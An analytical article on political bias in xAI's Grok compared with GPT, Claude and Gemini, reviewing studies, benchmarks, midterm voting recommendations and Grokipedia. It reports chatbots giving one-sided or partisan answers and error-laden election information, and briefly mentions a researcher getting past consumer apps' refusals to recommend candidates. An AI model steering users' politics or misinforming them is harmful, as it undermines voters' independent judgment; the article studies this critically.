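xAI stopped updating its public prompts before it released Grok 4.20. The company's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the collection, which was the week xAI released Grok 4.1. xAI was still using the page for other projects and had updated the code for X's recommendation feed on 10 September.

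The line about politically incorrect claims stayed in Grok's prompt at least until Grok 4.1. *Grok 4.1*, an unofficial record of that model's prompt, includes the line, its condition that claims be well substantiated, and an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI has not published anything showing whether later models have the same instructions.

In spring 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. xAI was also publishing its prompts a year earlier. Those old files are still online, and a reader could easily mistake them for the current ones. Without the current prompts, nobody can repeat the New York Times analysis on 2026 models, because it replayed prompts from specific dates. Researchers can still measure how those models answer, but they can't tell how much of the result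 comes from xAI's instructions.

### Left and right answers in the Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six models, including Grok 4.3. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reporters sent political questions through the APIs, without personalisation and with a limit of 30 words per answer. The Post sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both.

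The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, a report by the conservative site The Western Journal. For GPT-5.5 and Grok, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both sides |
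|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%, twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning arguments.

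The Post's results hardly support the Western Journal's headline, which counts Grok among the liberal chatbots. GPT-5.5's single purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so the Post must have counted about 30 answers per model. Grok's percentages then correspond to roughly 12 left-leaning answers, 10 right-leaning ones and 8 with both. A difference of two answers could easily disappear in a second run. Grok did give far more right-leaning answers than its rivals. In 2025, by contrast, Free Systems reported that American readers had judged Grok the most left-wing major model, though both the model and the way of judging it were different.

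Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning totals are nearly even across its 30 answers, but it gave both sides in about a quarter of them, while Gemini did so in nearly all of its answers. Political reticence concerns what each user is told, and someone who asks Grok a single question may hear only one side. Its answer on trans rights was entirely right-leaning, for example, and it answered another group of questions with only the progressive case.

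Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, studied how people respond to biased models. The Western Journal quotes her finding that "after just a few interactions", people were more likely to mirror the model's bias, regardless of their own party. Opposite slants would not cancel out for people who each saw only one of them.

The 30-word limit does not excuse the one-sided answers, since Gemini covered both sides within it. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both gave answers opposing the death penalty, a value question on which OpenAI's own rules favour an objective answer. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed detectable political bias. That figure was based partly on real traffic, most of which is presumably not about politics, so a model could meet it and still give one-sided answers to most disputed questions.

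The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention behind Grok's answer on trans rights, because it matched Musk's public position. That is possible, but Grok gave about ten right-leaning answers, and some of them were likely to match Musk's views even without intervention.

A high score for balance does not guarantee a good answer. When reporters asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's method counts this as balance, however weak the argument. The Decoder also points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. Giving both sides equal room on those subjects would be false balance.

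A different test ranked Grok first and Gemini last. Vetto, a company that publishes its own benchmarks, had a model play the user in political conversations of 26 to 30 messages and asked a panel of four models whether the chatbot had stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini may balance a single short answer well but give way when a user keeps pushing. If so, Grok's bluntness could be an advantage in a long conversation, because a model that gives way ends up repeating the user's politics.

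A study by Forum AI measured accuracy, the main promise of a "truth-seeking" chatbot, which neither of the other tests did. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok, it was nearly 52%, the worst of the four, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Counting answers with any error treats a wrong date like an invented candidate, so it exaggerates how often Grok seriously misled people, but the researchers judged all four chatbots the same way. The study also found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while the other chatbots' mostly favoured the left.

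### Whom to vote for in the 2026 midterms

*Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, an IBTimes UK article, describes a study by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The consumer Grok app and its main rival, ChatGPT, both declined to recommend candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Although Grok supposedly didn't equivocate, xAI had been cautious about elections since 2024, when it began sending users to vote.gov.

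Convovo's headline result came from the APIs. For nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races, the researchers gave each model access to web search and asked it whom to vote for. They told it to name one candidate and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
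| Choice with web search | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Sources it often used | X (41% of answers), a Christian conservative voter guide (39%), Turning Point Action (23%), and nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia | Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios, Reddit |
| Subjects it often searched for | Immigration, taxes, crime, energy | Healthcare, abortion |
| Choice in 30 races without search | Refused in 27, Democrat in 3 | Democrat in 24, Republican in 1, declined in 5 |

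Both models' party preferences held even where most voters favored the other party. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Still, Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat if the Republican faced a serious scandal. It also searched for both candidates more often than GPT did.

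The test without search suggests that the two models' preferences had different causes. GPT kept its Democratic preference when it had little more than the candidates' names, so Parikh concluded that the preference was "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training. Grok's Republican preference disappeared, and Parikh said the search terms and sources had determined its result.

As with Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions in 2025, the model may have taken its verdict from what it found. Ballotpedia lists candidates' positions but doesn't recommend a vote, while a partisan voter guide answers the question Convovo asked. That does not explain why Grok found conservative guides rather than progressive ones. Training may have influenced its search terms, in which case some of the preference would also be in Grok's weights. Giving each model the other's search results would help separate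 the effect of the search results from that of the weights.

Thirty races are a small sample, and Grok may have refused because it knew too little about the candidates rather than out of reticence. Still, when told not to hedge, it refused far more often than GPT.

Other research supports the idea that sources can decide a chatbot's recommendation. During Japan's election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, including a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and collected 36,300 responses. All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning profiles. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to the sources the models could reach. A developer can therefore affect a chatbot's political advice by choosing the chatbot's sources, without writing a political instruction.

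Convovo also found that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers had not written and could not see. Parikh said these could be "hidden instructions". They could also be something ordinary, such as a description of the search tool or the safety text that xAI places before requests to some of its models. But Convovo could not rule out a political instruction, and xAI's prompt collection is too outdated to help. Musk gave more than $445 million to political groups in this election cycle, mostly to support Republicans, so xAI has good reason to publish the text.

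OpenAI objected that the study had tested a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, which "doesn't reflect the experience people have" in ChatGPT. The objection applies equally to Grok, and good evidence supports it for ChatGPT. In the last days before the election, researchers had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on, the answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, mainly in what they emphasised. Nobody appears to have run the same audit with Grok users.

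Parikh later got around both consumer apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the API results. He expects the same leanings to affect broader conversations, such as those about which issues matter most. That seems likely if Grok searches for crime and immigration while ChatGPT searches for healthcare, though Convovo's test did not measure this effect.

A year earlier, Grok had leaned Democratic in a less formal test. In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media showed it sample ballots, including one for California's Proposition 50, which let the state adopt a congressional map that favoured Democrats. *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) reports that Grok said it couldn't vote for him but would mark "YES". One writer's attempt is weak evidence about Grok's politics in general, but it does show that Grok was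 willing to give a voting recommendation then, and that its recommendations were not always Republican.

### PoliticsBench and the scoring of certainty

*PoliticsBench* measured how models respond when a story forces them to take sides. Khetan and Khetan wrote 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one, the model plays a resident of a city that installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group asks the resident to sue, crime falls, and then the system falsely flags the resident as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and its public response.

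Three judge models score each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the benchmark combines these scores into a total from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models tested were clearly on the left, with averages between about 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, the only average on the right, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. Other parts of the paper give Grok's overall score as −17.84 and −22.7, so its exact position is uncertain.

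Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. On the cameras, it argued for privacy against the police, a position more libertarian than conventionally conservative. It also showed the strongest commitment to its positions, averaging 4.73 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for Claude.

That firmness lowered Grok's political score, because the benchmark treats moral certainty as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one. For each trait, it subtracts 10 from the judges' score and multiplies the result by a weight, which is negative for right-wing traits. Grok scored 17.87 for moral certainty, which has a weight of −1, so it lost 7.87 points. Claude scored 10.04 and lost almost nothing. On nuanced pragmatism, Claude gained 6.78 points and Grok 0.14. Together, the two traits account for about 14 of the 45 points between the models in the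 paper's trait-by-trait results. A model that expressed socialist views with complete certainty would also lose points for moral certainty. *PoliticsBench* is therefore clearer evidence of Grok's bluntness relative to the other models than of how far right it was.

Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score three control responses, and the balanced one scored +15.5 rather than zero. Relative to that score, Grok's average was about 23 points to the right, Llama's was about 23 points to the left, and Claude's was about 9 points to the left. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but one was Grok 4.1 itself and another was the Claude model being tested.

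### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and presented the new site as a more neutral alternative. Its articles are useful evidence because no user was goading Grok or demanding a one-word answer when it wrote them.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The study used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy and immigration, to find out whom the bias helped.

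The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Both encyclopedias tended to flatter politicians. Wikipedia favoured social liberals, which gives some support to Musk's complaint about it. Grokipedia, his alternative, was harder on social liberals and favoured politicians on the economic right.

These percentages depend heavily on the judges. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so a different panel could have produced a much higher or lower figure for both sites. The comparison between the sites is more reliable, because all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings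 on 100 pairs, about 86% of the ratings did not change. They did not have people rate the articles, and repeating the ratings with the same models would not reveal a bias that all four share.

Language models have begun to cite Grokipedia, and developers may train future models on it. A slant in its articles could then reach people who have never used Grok, even through chatbots whose developers ask them to be balanced.
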